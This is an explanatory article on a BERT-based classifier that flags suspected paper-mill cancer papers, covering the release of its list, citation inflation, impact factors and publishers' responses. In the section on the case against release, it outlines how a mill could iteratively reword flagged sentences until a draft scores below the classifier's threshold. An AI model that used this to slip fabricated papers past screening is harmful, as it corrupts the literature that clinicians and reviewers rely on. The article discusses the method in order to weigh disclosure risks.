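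The list also matters to readers. The classifier flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers, but a doctor compiling a systematic review (a study that gathers all the research on a question) can't see which ones. Bishop says people who write such reviews already report that fraudulent articles make their work slower and less accurate. Some suspect papers also influence decisions outside research. Of the nearly 2,000 publications in McIntosh's network, 12 were cited in clinical guidelines, 57 in policy documents and 480 in patents.

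Journals may take a long time to warn readers. Byrne and colleagues identified 712 genetics papers with problems, and 97% of them remained uncorrected, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

Finally, authors can't respond to a flag they don't know about. Scancar and colleagues do publish totals for some journals, which can cast suspicion on everyone who published there. The classifier flagged 2,834 of the 4,199 cancer papers in *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, or about 67%. An honest author in that journal has no easy way to show that their paper wasn't flagged.

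### The case against

The main danger in releasing the model is that paper mills could use it to evade detection. A mill with a copy could score a draft, reword the sentences with the highest probabilities, and repeat until the average fell below the threshold. For the same reason, the three journals piloting the classifier do not tell authors when it flags their manuscripts.

Secrecy gives only partial protection, however. The Retraction Watch Database, PubMed and the original BERT model are all public, and the BMJ paper explains how the team combined them, so a mill with some technical skill could build a rough imitation. The list would make this easier by revealing the classifier's results for 2.6 million papers, whereas the team had only 4,404 labelled papers for training and internal testing. Publishing either the list or the model would therefore reveal part of the other. Neither would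 help a mill hide papers it has already published, since it cannot reword their abstracts.

The stronger objection to a public list is that it would be unfair to honest authors. Even by the more favourable of the two estimates from the test results, about 21,000 flagged papers are genuine. If each has five authors, the list would put more than 100,000 of their names under suspicion.

Readers are unlikely to keep in mind the difference between a flag and a finding. In June, Nissen, Parrish and colleagues (2026), in *Shining the Spotlight*, told readers of a newsletter for medical publication professionals that 10% of cancer publications "could be fabricated". They cited the BMJ paper and a trade journal's news story about it. All five belong to a subcommittee on predatory practices at the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals, though they were not writing on the society's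 behalf. If specialists can present a flag rate as a rate of possible fabrication, a hiring committee could easily treat a candidate's flagged paper as possibly fabricated.

An author who loses a job or a grant over a mistaken flag might also sue for defamation. Publishers are wary even of readers' comments. BMJ Group tells commenters that it will not usually pay to confirm its own judgement that something is libellous. A list with a clear disclaimer would be safer than a list of "fake papers", but it would not give the author any evidence to examine.

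### How public evidence differs on PubPeer and the Problematic Paper Screener

Investigators already name suspect papers in public every day. On PubPeer, they usually comment on one paper at a time and show what they think is wrong with it. René Aquarius, for example, posted a compilation of western blots, images of dark bands that show whether a sample contains a certain protein. The same blots seemed to appear in a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats and in several other articles. Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) reports that images from the study turned up in 23 unrelated papers and that the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted the study.

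Anyone can put two blots side by side and judge whether they match, so commenters can remain anonymous without weakening the evidence. The authors can reply with the original image or explain how a mix-up happened. A duplicated image doesn't prove that a paper mill was involved, but it gives the authors and the journal a specific question to answer.

The Problematic Paper Screener is closer to the cancer classifier because software does the searching. This public website, developed by Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and colleagues, lists papers with suspicious features such as tortured phrases, for example "bosom peril" in place of "breast cancer". A clumsy translation could produce such a phrase, so a listing does not prove fraud either. But readers can find the phrase in the paper and judge how much it matters.

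Labbé and Byrne used software in a similar way to check genetic sequences. Byrne had noticed a flurry of similar papers about a rare gene she was studying, and the sequences they gave did not match the gene. According to Bishop, the pair's automated search of 12,000 human gene papers found about 700 with wrong sequences. Other scientists can confirm an error, whatever its cause, by comparing the printed sequence with a public gene database.

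A flag from the cancer classifier doesn't give an author anything that specific to rebut. Publishing the sentence scores would help only a little, because they would show which sentences raised the average but not why.

The cancer team did not object to public lists as such, and they took the suspected mill papers for their external test from one, the "Spreadsheet of spreadsheets", which a PubPeer user called Hoya Camphorifolia maintains. Richardson also posts datasets on his website, including the one of mill advertisements and prices. In these cases the public gets the evidence, or at least a lead to it, along with the name.

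It may be best to release the list of flagged papers in stages, as investigators find independent evidence against them. The team could start with the 630 flagged papers that earlier studies had already reported for wrong sequences or doubtful cell lines. They could then compare the rest of the list with PubPeer and the Problematic Paper Screener, and publish the matches with the specific concern about each. Meanwhile, outside researchers could receive the full list under an agreement not to name authors, and could send test abstracts to the team for scoring. This would leave many readers without a warning for some time, but it would avoid naming tens of thousands of genuine papers because of their wording alone.

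### "Closing the paper mines"

Six days after the cancer study appeared, Barnett and Byrne published *Closing the Paper Mines* in *Accountability in Research*. They called for limits on papers mass-produced from open datasets. A "paper mine" extracts trivial or meaningless findings from such data, often with the help of a language model. Nissen and colleagues quote Barnett and Byrne's description of the miners as "moving on when the quarry is exhausted."

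NHANES, a large US survey of health and nutrition, is a popular source of data for formulaic papers. Pairing each of 100 measurements in such a survey with each of 100 diseases would give 10,000 possible papers. Even if no measurement were related to any disease, about 500 pairs would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, cite a count of formulaic NHANES papers that rose from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

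AI has made this kind of work very fast. Barnett and Spick say they showed how to write a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, without a human choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. They estimate that mass-produced papers now outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one for some datasets. Byrne and Spick co-wrote *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026), which describes a surge of papers based on open health data, many of them misleading or biologically implausible.

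Most methods for detecting fake laboratory papers are of little use here because the data are real, so there are no copied blots or wrong sequences to find. The cancer classifier would probably miss many of these papers too, because it was trained largely on laboratory research, and it flagged fewer than 2% of epidemiology papers.

The publishers PLOS and Frontiers refuse studies based only on NHANES unless the authors add further research. Barnett and Spick call such "mining bans" necessary but second best, because the bans also shut out honest researchers. They would prefer people to register a protocol, a public plan of the analysis, before receiving the data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* recommends that data providers issue access keys and application numbers, which would make it harder to search the data first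 and invent a question afterwards. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* argues more broadly for preventive controls, reasoning that unethical users will exploit any open dataset.

Access controls alone may not achieve much. Researchers must already apply to use UK Biobank, a large store of British health and genetic data, yet *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* notes warnings that low-quality papers based on it are proliferating. The journal has set reporting rules for papers that use such data instead of relying on restricted access. Barnett and Spick also concede that fraudsters could register thousands of possible analyses in advance.

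Some editors worry about any retreat from openness. In *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) draw on their experience at *PLOS Medicine* to argue that shared data can expose inconsistencies and implausible patterns. This is a good argument for making authors share the data behind their own experiments, since faked laboratory work is easiest to expose through its data. The argument is weaker for paper mines, where everyone can already see the data and the problem is how people choose their questions. A journal could reasonably require open data from a laboratory and a registered protocol from someone analysing NHANES.

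Barnett and Spick think the only lasting solution is to reduce the demand for papers. They want institutions to stop requiring students to publish where a paper serves no real purpose, and funders to judge applicants on their five best papers instead of how many they have published. Bishop also blames judging researchers by their numbers of publications and citations. Such changes would take customers away from both the mills and the mines, but journals can't make them without the universities, funders and governments that set the rules for promotion.

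## What did the follow-up study find about citations to flagged papers?

Employers and funders in many countries reward publication in journals with a high impact factor, and they often count a researcher's citations too. A mill that can supply citations can therefore sell them as well as authorship. Barnett's group looked for signs of this trade in leading cancer journals. They posted the study as a preprint on bioRxiv in May 2026, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it in October. Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as unflagged ones soon after publication, although fewer people read them. One would expect this pattern if citations were being traded, but the researchers did not observe any sales.

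### More citations but fewer readers

The team ran the classifier from the BMJ study on 33,159 papers from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact journals of molecular oncology, the study of cancer at the level of genes and proteins. The classifier flagged 4,085 (12.3%), some of them probably by mistake. Nineteen of the journals had at least one flagged paper. The exception, *Nature Cancer*, only began publishing in 2020.

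The 12.3% is higher than the 9.87% for cancer research as a whole, but the two samples differ. The new one leaves out the early 2000s, when flags were rare, and covers a kind of laboratory research in which the classifier flags many papers, so the higher figure doesn't mean that prestigious journals are worse than others. Barnett drew the more modest conclusion that mills don't publish only in journals with low impact factors, although some people had assumed they did.

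Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), based on a news-agency report, says that flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than other articles within one to three years of publication. If the average unflagged paper had 20 citations by then, the average flagged one would have 30 to 40. The gap was widest in the first years and narrowed as the papers aged. News headlines simplified these findings. One says that fake papers get twice the citations of real ones, which presents the top of the range as the typical result and treats every flagged paper as fake.

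Averages can mislead here because a few papers collect most of the citations in any journal. *The "impact factor" revisited* cites an analysis of three biochemical journals in which the most cited 15% of articles drew half of all citations. With about 4,000 flagged papers, a handful of highly cited ones can't account for the whole difference, but they could account for much of the difference within a single journal and year.

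The flagged papers had more citations but fewer readers and fewer online accesses. The low readership is more surprising than the citation counts, because scientists usually open a paper before citing it. The team also found that flagged papers mostly cite, and are cited by, other flagged papers, and suspects that paper mills are citing their own earlier products.

René Aquarius of Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, who posted the duplicated western blots described earlier, said that integrity investigators had long suspected mills of inflating citations. He said it was great to see this confirmed in such a clever way. "Confirmed" is a little strong, since other causes might produce the odd pattern of citations and readers that the study found, but it is the pattern investigators had predicted.

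### How much flagged papers could raise a journal's average

A journal's impact factor for 2023 is the number of citations made in 2023 to its papers from 2021 and 2022, divided by the number of those papers. Citations made five years after publication don't count, so extra citations that flagged papers receive early raise a journal's impact factor even if the gap between flagged and unflagged papers later closes.

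Barnett's group estimated the effect using a measure they created, the two-year citation rate. They found that suspected mill papers may have raised this rate at the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research* (JECCR) by 10% to 21% a year. The rate is a stand-in for the impact factor. We can't simply take 10% to 21% off the journal's official figure, because Clarivate, the company that publishes impact factors, has its own rules about which articles and citations to count.

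It doesn't take many papers to produce a rise of this size. Suppose that a share f of a journal's papers receive r times as many citations as the rest, and that the rest average c citations each. Then:

journal's average = (1 − f) × c + f × r × c = c × [1 + f(r − 1)]

If c is the average number of citations to a journal's unflagged papers, f is the share of its papers that are flagged, and r is the ratio of the flagged papers' average to c, then the journal's overall average is higher than c by a proportion of f(r − 1). In a journal with 200 papers, 40 of them flagged, f is 0.2. If the unflagged papers average 10 citations and the flagged ones 15, r is 1.5. The journal has 1,600 + 600 = 2,200 citations, or 11 per paper, which is 10% more than the average for unflagged papers.

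To produce the reported rise, flagged papers would need to make up 10% to 21% of the papers in JECCR if they had twice as many citations as the others, or 20% to 42% if they had one and a half times as many.

This calculation uses the unflagged papers to estimate how the journal would have done without paper mills. That could understate the effect, because flagged papers also cite unflagged ones and so raise the baseline. It could also overstate the effect, because some flagged papers may be honest work on popular subjects that would have attracted extra citations anyway.

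### What the 57% refers to

许 also reports that at both JECCR and *Molecular Cancer*, 57% of citations "come from" flagged papers, in a literal translation. Taken literally, this means that flagged papers made 57% of the citations to the two journals. But it could also mean that the journals' own flagged papers received 57% of the citations, as when people say that a journal's citations come from its best papers. BMC, part of Springer Nature, publishes both journals and is reviewing the findings.

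Read literally, the 57% figure means that more than half of the journals' citations come from suspect papers, many of which other journals may have published. Removing those citations would leave 43% of the total, so they would have inflated it by about 133%, far above the 10% to 21% estimated for JECCR. Both results could still be correct if the JECCR estimate counts only excess citations, or if the 57% covers only citations among the 33,159 papers in the study.

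The other reading can be checked with the formula above:

| Flagged share of the journal's papers | Citations per flagged paper, relative to the rest | Rise in the journal's average | Share of citations received by flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 10% | 27% |
| 21% | 2 times | 21% | 35% |
| 42% | 1.5 times | 21% | 52% |
| 48% | 1.44 times | 21% | 57% |
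| 40% | 2 times | 40% | 57% |

Flagged papers would have to make up almost half of JECCR's papers to receive 57% of its citations while raising its citation average by 21%. That share would be high for a journal of its standing but is possible, since the classifier flagged 67% of the cancer papers in *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*. The 57% and 21% figures also don't have to match exactly, because the 57% may cover more years of citations than the two-year rate does.

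The arithmetic therefore slightly favours the view that flagged papers received the 57%, but the literal wording favours the view that they made those citations, as does Rediff's summary that flagged papers mostly receive citations from one another. 许 doesn't define the figure, so repeating it as evidence for either view would be unwise.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier also points to a problem at *Molecular Cancer*. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* found 91 papers in the journal with at least one wrongly identified nucleotide sequence. Those papers had 7,932 citations on Google Scholar, an average of about 87, and 33 had at least 100. Only ten had published corrections, mostly about images.

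Those citation counts show that other scientists rely on faulty papers, but without a comparison with sound papers in *Molecular Cancer*, they don't show that faulty papers are cited more. The journal is prominent, and its sound papers also attract many citations.

### Are citations sold along with papers?

Barnett told reporters that a dishonest researcher who buys a mill's product gets high citations as part of the deal, along with a published paper. In a news item reposted by NYU, Cyril Labbé, one of the developers of the Problematic Paper Screener, had already explained how this could work: "Paper mills have the ability to insert citations into papers that they are selling." A mill that writes a hundred manuscripts a year also writes a hundred reference lists, and it can add an earlier customer's paper to each with almost no extra work.

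There is good evidence that people sell citations. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes how researchers bought citations for an author they had invented. But Google Scholar indexes a much wider range of documents than the databases behind impact factors, so the purchase doesn't show that citations in established journals are as easy to buy.

For Better Science's *the citation payola* (2025) describes a broker's scheme that could reach such journals. An author who joins adds references to other clients' papers, which need only be in the same broad field, such as materials science. The broker then adds the author's own paper to the pool and asks other clients to cite it. The broker promises a number of citations within a set time, for example 30 in the next year.

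Such a scheme in cancer research would produce an early surge of citations, few readers, and groups of papers that cite one another. But the broker doesn't have to write or sell the papers. Some clients might have done real experiments and paid only for the citations. The pattern would then show that someone had manipulated the citations, but not that the paper was fake or that a mill had produced it.

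Mills could also cite papers they had already sold without charging for the citations. A mill that reuses a template may also reuse its reference list, perhaps because finding new references takes time, and earlier customers would then gain citations. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Barnett, Byrne and a colleague reported that the discussion sections of retracted mill papers in cancer journals with impact factors of 7 or more introduced new references that may have been superfluous. This would fit either deliberate padding or careless copying, both of which are easy in a discussion section because an author can add a sentence about related work without changing the results.

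Some of the citations may come from scientists citing flagged papers in good faith, rather than from mills or their customers. Patents and policy documents also cited the papers in McIntosh's authorship-for-sale network, though their writers had no obvious reason to trade citations.

Investigators could test the idea of a package deal more directly by looking for advertisements that offer a paper and a number of citations for a single price, or by finding customers' contracts. They could also sample references from flagged papers and ask specialists whether each one supports the sentence that cites it, without telling them which papers were flagged. A high share of irrelevant references would be hard to explain by honest interest in a shared subject.

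### Could shared topics explain the pattern?

Scientists mostly cite work on their own subject, and the classifier flags some subjects far more often than others, so groups of flagged papers can end up citing one another even if nobody trades citations.

Suppose that a field has two topics with equal numbers of papers, and that 90% of citations stay within a topic. The classifier flags 40% of papers on the effects of single genes in cancer cells, but only 5% of papers on the other topic. Within each topic, authors choose references without regard to whether the classifier would flag them. Even so, 33% of the citations in flagged papers would go to other flagged papers, compared with 19% of the citations in unflagged papers. This difference would arise because most flagged papers are on the single-gene topic, and papers mostly cite others on their own topic.

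This problem affects the clusters most, because the classifier labels the papers at both ends of each citation. The finding that flagged papers have more citations in total is less affected, since it depends only on the cited paper's label. It could still be wrong if the classifier is more likely to flag papers on fashionable topics. The narrowing of the gap over time doesn't show whether this is happening, because interest in a fashionable molecule fades too.

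The readership data are the best evidence against this objection. A fashionable topic should bring a paper more readers as well as more citations, but the flagged papers had fewer readers. The classifier had no access to either count, so a shared label can't have directly created the mismatch between them.

All 20 journals publish molecular oncology and have high impact factors, which limits some differences in subject and journal prominence between flagged and unflagged papers. But flagged papers were concentrated in a few of the journals, including *Molecular Cancer* and JECCR, and this could distort a comparison across the whole group. For example, one journal might average 40 citations per paper and have 40% of its papers flagged, while another of equal size averages 15 citations and has 5% flagged. Even if flagged and unflagged papers were cited equally often within each journal, the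 flagged papers would average 37 citations across both journals and the unflagged ones 25, a difference of about 50%.

Comparing papers within the same journal and year would remove this effect. The JECCR estimate covers a single journal, so differences between journals can't explain it. Those differences also don't explain the low readership well, because highly cited journals normally have many readers.

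Readership counts also have weaknesses. About two thirds of the flagged papers in the BMJ study came from Chinese institutions. If scientists in China are more likely to cite those papers and tend to read them through services that the counts leave out, the papers will seem less read than they are. Scientists also cite papers after seeing only the abstract, or copy a reference from someone else's article, which is poor scholarship but doesn't involve payment. A paper reporting that a certain gene speeds the growth of liver cancer cells is easy to cite this way because the title contains the whole claim.

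Researchers could address most of these objections by pairing each flagged paper with an unflagged one on the same molecule and cancer, from the same journal, year and country, and then comparing their citations and readers. If the flagged papers still had many more citations and fewer readers, neither popularity nor differences in how scientists in different countries read papers would be a plausible explanation. 许's account does not mention any matching by topic.

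To interpret the clusters, researchers need to estimate how many citations to expect from shared subjects alone. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021) developed a method for doing this with journals in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*. The method looks for groups of journals that exchange citations at a much higher rate than a null model of normal citation behaviour predicts. The null model allows for journals in the same scientific community citing one another more. A similar model for individual papers could show how much of the clustering remains after accounting for topic.

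It would also help to identify suspect papers without the classifier. Researchers could start by checking whether the 91 *Molecular Cancer* papers with wrong sequences cite one another more often than matched papers with correct sequences do. When Scancar and colleagues checked papers with such errors, the classifier flagged most of them, so its labels probably reflect more than topic. Finding clusters among papers chosen only for their wrong sequences would be much stronger evidence.

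QUT's *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026) refers to the "likely manipulation" of citation numbers, which is a fair description of the evidence. Rediff's headline omits "likely". The team suggest these signs could help with future screening. A mismatch between papers' citation counts and reader numbers would be a useful lead for investigators, partly because mills can't hide it by rewording an abstract. But the mismatch takes a year or more to appear, and mills could respond by paying for automated downloads.

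### Why a flag doesn't change an impact factor

Since the 2025 edition of its *Journal Citation Reports*, Clarivate has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the total it uses to calculate impact factors. It still counts the retracted papers themselves in the number of papers it divides that total by.

This can lower a journal's average by more than the suspect papers had raised it. In the earlier example, 40 flagged papers out of 200 raised the average from 10 citations to 11. If the journal retracted all 40 in time, Clarivate would remove their 600 citations but still divide by 200, and the average would fall to 8. The rule stops journals from benefiting from retracted papers, but it also penalises an editor who acts quickly.

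A journal may lose nothing if its editor is slow to retract a paper. Citations to a paper published in 2021 count toward the journal's impact factors for 2022 and 2023. If the journal retracts the paper in 2026, both figures have long been public, and authors have already used them to decide where to submit their work. The journal would keep any benefit unless Clarivate recalculated the old impact factors.

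A flag does not affect the impact factor calculation because it is not a retraction, and Clarivate would have to ask the team for its list to know which papers were flagged. Removing citations because of a flag would also lower the impact factors of honest journals.

Clarivate can act on unusual citation patterns without waiting for a retraction. HKU's *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 2* explains that Clarivate can suppress a journal's impact factor for citation stacking, or excessive citation between journals. It also excluded more than 1,000 researchers from its 2023 list of highly cited scientists over fears of citation gaming and extremely high output. To use the stacking rule against *Molecular Cancer* or JECCR, Clarivate would need to show that particular journals were exchanging too many citations. A mill that spread its citations over dozens of journals could raise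 both journals' citation averages without creating such a pattern between any two journals.

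## What have publishers and journals said and done?

Publishers largely decide whether anyone examines the flagged papers, because a flag has no automatic consequences. BMC, the Springer Nature company that publishes *Molecular Cancer* and JECCR, said in July 2026 that it was reviewing the citation findings. As of 5 December 2026, no public response to either study had been found from Elsevier, Wiley, Spandidos Publications, Verduci Editore or International Scientific Literature. These publishers may have investigated papers without announcing it.

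### Large numbers and high shares

Scancar and colleagues name the three publishers with the most flagged papers and the six with the highest shares. They compared shares only among the 25 publishers with the most flags, so a smaller publisher could have a higher share than any in this table.

| Publisher | Flagged cancer papers | Share of its cancer papers |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 40,293 | around 10% |
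| Elsevier | 39,753 | around 10% |
| Wiley | 28,330 | around 10% |
| Spandidos Publications | 19,043 | 38% |
| E-Century Publishing | 4,620 | 44% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 30% |
| Ivyspring International | 3,065 | 30% |
| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 45% |

Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley published 41% of the flagged papers, mainly because they publish so much. The share of each publisher's cancer papers that was flagged is close to the 9.87% for cancer research as a whole. Their flagged papers are spread over more than 500 journals and 26 years, or no more than about eight a year for the average journal. An editor who reads manuscripts one at a time could easily miss a resemblance between eight papers. A large publisher therefore has to search across its journals to find mill papers, and only its central staff can do that.

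The other six publishers produced 3.3% of the cancer papers but 13% of the flagged ones. The figures for Verduci and International Scientific Literature each come from a single journal, *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences* and *Medical Science Monitor* respectively. When the classifier flags two thirds of a journal's cancer papers, somebody should examine the papers, how the journal chose its reviewers, and why its editors accepted so many similar manuscripts, and the editors can't do this themselves if they were involved.

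A journal could also have a high share of flagged papers for an innocent reason, if it mostly attracts routine laboratory work from Chinese hospitals and the classifier tends to flag such work by mistake. Suppose the classifier catches 87% of mill papers and wrongly flags 30% of honest ones, which is a very high error rate. About 15% of the flags at Verduci's journal would then be mistaken, compared with about two thirds of those at Spandidos. Verduci's figure is therefore hard to explain by error, while how to interpret Spandidos's depends on a false-positive rate that nobody has measured. For a publisher with 10% of its papers flagged, the error rates from the two BMJ tests imply that between 8% and 41% of the flags are mistaken.

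The comparison may also be unfair to publishers that have retracted a lot of mill papers. The classifier was trained on retracted papers in the Retraction Watch set. Wiley, through its subsidiary Hindawi, published more of these than any other publisher, followed by Spandidos and Informa. The classifier may therefore be better at recognising the kinds of paper that mills sent to those publishers than the kinds they sent to publishers that have retracted very little. The flagged totals also include papers that journals have already retracted, though the 2,270 retractions tagged "paper mill" would make up less than 1% of the flags even if the classifier flagged all of them.

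### BMC's review of the citation findings

BMC's publishing director, Selene Carey, gave the clearest response to either study. 许 reported on 7 July 2026, six weeks after the citation preprint appeared, that Carey was organising people to review the team's findings and would take action where appropriate. While the review was under way, she would not comment on whether suspect papers had inflated the impact factors of BMC's journals.

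*Nature* published a news report on the citation study at about the same time. *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, a July 2026 *Nature* newsletter, summarised the report and linked to it. 许's article contains much of the same information and may draw on that report, but 许 does not say where or to whom Carey made her comments.

Springer Nature owns both *Nature* and BMC, so one part of the company was publicising findings that another part was reviewing. The newsletter did not play down the findings, and it repeated the overstated claim that apparent paper-mill papers get twice as many citations as "genuine articles".

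Carey has committed to reviewing the findings about citations, which is a different task from deciding whether each flagged paper is fake. BMC might conclude that somebody manipulated citations to real research, that the citations to a fake paper were legitimate, or that both journals simply published a lot of work on popular molecules. Only some of these conclusions would give it grounds to retract anything.

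BMC should be able to get further than Barnett's group did, because a publisher normally keeps each submitted manuscript and the reviewers' reports, while outsiders usually see only the final reference list. The current and former editors of a pharmacology journal describe "review mills", which produce poor peer reviews that usually ask the author to cite particular articles (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026, in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*). Suppose a manuscript arrived at BMC with 35 references and was published with 45, and eight of the ten additions were flagged papers. BMC could look up which reviewer had asked for them. If the eight had instead been in the submitted version, suspicion would fall on the authors or on whoever wrote the manuscript for them.

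This would catch only one kind of trade, since a mill that writes both the citing and the cited paper doesn't need a reviewer's help. Also, other publishers published many of the papers that cite BMC's journals, so BMC would need their cooperation to trace those references.

No outcome of BMC's review was publicly known by 5 December 2026, five months after Carey's comments. The result would be much more useful if BMC published how many papers it checked, how it chose them and what it found, even without naming any. A statement that it had "taken appropriate action" would not help readers judge the flags.

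### What the largest publishers say about their existing checks

Several publishers have described their work against paper mills in general terms, but not in reply to the studies. Their descriptions give some idea of their capacity to deal with the flagged papers.

Springer Nature reports in *Research Integrity*, a page on its website, that it made 1,462 retractions in 2025 across all subjects. Of these, 833 were for papers published before January 2024, the period that covers most of the flags. Even if all 833 had been cancer papers, the company would need nearly 50 years at that pace to retract all the papers the classifier flagged in its journals. Many of the flags are probably mistaken, but if only half were right, the retractions would still take about 24 years.

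Springer Nature says that its submission system runs automated checks before a manuscript reaches an editor. In *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature*, it says that it values integrity sleuths and works with them on investigations. It also chairs the governance board of the STM Integrity Hub, through which publishers coordinate their efforts, and has shared one of its AI tools there. Cooperation matters particularly for detecting paper mills, because a mill can send the same template to several publishers and each will see only its own copy.

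Elsevier's most relevant statement came before either study. Stuckey (2025) wrote on the company's website on 25 July that the number of ethical concerns about papers had risen with the volume of publications. These concerns came from Elsevier's own checks, readers and sleuths. The cancer preprint appeared almost six weeks later, so the article shows that Elsevier already recognised the problem, but not what the company thinks of the 39,753 flags.

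Wiley had more direct experience with paper mills. After it bought Hindawi, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years, a much more drastic response than any to the cancer studies. It now has nearly 30 people in its integrity department, according to Zimmer and Bousquet, whose journal, *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology*, is a Wiley title. Even at two hours per paper, checking Wiley's 28,330 flagged papers would occupy the whole department full-time for about a year. A proper investigation takes longer, because someone has to write to the authors and wait for their answers.

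Zimmer and Bousquet also report that they reject 10% to 15% of their roughly 500 submissions a year, or 50 to 75 manuscripts, for "ethical concerns" before any other assessment. This rate has little to do with the similar share of flagged papers at Wiley, because it covers every kind of ethical problem in rejected manuscripts, whereas the flags concern the wording of accepted cancer papers. The editors' experience suggests that screening can stop many problem manuscripts before publication, at least at a journal whose editors look for them.

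Paper mills were already taking up much of publishers' time before either study. An article republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) quotes Sabina Alam, director of publishing ethics and integrity at the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. None of the 175 ethics cases that reached her team in 2019 concerned paper mills, compared with about half of the almost 4,000 cases in 2023. Some of this increase may come from better detection.

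### Does being small help?

Small publishers may have an advantage in dealing with paper mills, according to *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026). Alice Black, head of editorial and research integrity at Australia's CSIRO Publishing, says in the article that her company can put "human eyes on every paper" and assess by hand any that raise concerns.

In the BMJ figures, the highest shares of flagged papers are at publishers much smaller than Springer Nature or Elsevier, and in two cases at a single journal. This gives little support to the idea that being small is enough to keep such papers out. A small publisher has fewer papers to check, but also fewer specialists to check them and fewer manuscripts to compare. Careful reading is better at exposing an experiment that makes no sense than at exposing a reused template.

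Barnett also criticizes journals in the same article, saying that "a lot of journals don't ask questions." He found that researchers had used three datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, in 135 published papers. He describes one of the datasets as comically bad. Presumably at least one editor read each paper, so human readers help only if they ask where the data came from.

Verduci's journal, Eur Rev Med Pharmacol Sci, has acted on some suspect papers, but apparently for reasons unconnected with the cancer study. In January, it retracted a batch of articles from 2018 to 2020 because of duplicated and manipulated figures (*Retraction Note*, 2026). According to the notice, readers had raised concerns on PubPeer, and none of the corresponding authors responded when asked for their original data. The journal published more retraction notes in March and April, including one for a paper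 on gastric cancer.

Crediting the classifier with such retractions would require evidence that a flag led the journal to look at the paper. It isn't enough that the retractions followed the preprint and concern a journal with an exceptionally high share of flagged papers. The same applies to the retraction of a liver cancer paper covered in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026). That paper relied mainly on SMMC-7721, a cell line that cancer biologists widely know to be faulty.

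### Publishers have not publicly challenged the classifier

In the statements described above, no publisher disputes the study's method. This is a little surprising, because publishers could have raised good objections, such as the lack of a proper test on ordinary Chinese papers. The criticism has come from the letter writers in *The BMJ* and from Adam Day of Clear Skies.

Publishers would be in an awkward position if they objected that outsiders can't check the cancer classifier, because the same is true of much of the screening software they use. Zimmer and Bousquet explain that the makers of commercial screening tools keep their methods secret to stop paper mills from adapting. An editor may receive a warning that a manuscript has a "high risk" of coming from a mill, but little information with which to judge it.

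Publishers could measure how often the flags are right instead of just objecting, because they have some of the evidence needed. Elsevier, for example, could ask Barnett for the list of its 39,753 flagged papers and choose 400 at random. By examining the images, reagents and authorship of all 400, its staff could estimate the share with serious problems to within about five percentage points. Mixing in 400 unflagged papers on similar subjects would make this the blind comparison described earlier.

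This test would take far less work than checking every flag, and Elsevier could publish the totals without naming any authors. Several publishers could run it jointly so that no company would be alone in publishing embarrassing figures.

### Changes in policy

The closest thing to a policy change is the trial of the classifier at three journals owned by an unnamed major publisher. The trial began before *The BMJ* published the study, so it is not a response to the published paper. It covers only new manuscripts, not papers already in print.

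Journals can change their rules quickly when a problem affects them directly. Zimmer and Bousquet say that several have stopped accepting letters to the editor after a surge of letters that AI had probably written. PLOS and Frontiers restricted papers based only on the NHANES health survey when formulaic submissions grew. Editors could define the submissions they no longer wanted in both cases, but they can't refuse all papers about one gene in one kind of cancer cell, because honest laboratories write those too.

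Scientists use letters to journals to point out errors in published papers, and the public argument over whether the classifier is biased against Chinese authors took place largely in letters to *The BMJ*. A journal that closes its letters page to keep out AI-written letters also makes it harder for readers to report a suspect paper where other readers would see the warning.

### An editorial in a cancer journal

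The BMJ's editorial warned that paper mills might affect clinical decisions. The only editorial found so far from a specialist cancer journal is *Paper mills in the scientific literature* (Grigorescu, 2026), which responded to the study on 3 June in a Romanian journal of oncology and haematology.

Grigorescu accepts the finding as alarming and writes that nearly 10% of the papers "could potentially originate from paper mills". He does not mention the team's warning that about 30% of the flags may be mistaken. He says Romania has the same problem because promotion there often depends on publications. He also worries about open-access journals that charge authors a large fee for almost instant publication with little or no peer review.

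He proposes that a journal should count as credible if it checks manuscripts with AI and has a team of internationally recognised reviewers, whether or not it charges authors. He would like sponsors to support journals that meet this standard and are free for authors. Without author fees, these journals would not have the incentive to accept bad papers for money that exists at the journals he criticises.

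But the rest of the standard would be hard to meet. Zimmer and Bousquet say that journals often have to approach 30 or 40 people to find two willing reviewers, and that in 2024 their own journal contacted more than 2,000 experts for about 500 submissions. A small free journal would compete for the same people. Well-known reviewers are no guarantee either, since the classifier also flagged many papers in prestigious journals, which can attract better reviewers than almost any other journal can. Zimmer and Bousquet also warn that mills try to get their own people appointed to editorial boards, and that some authors invent reviewers to assess their own work. A journal following Grigorescu's advice would need to confirm that each recognised expert had written the review submitted under their name.

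## How does screening at submission work?

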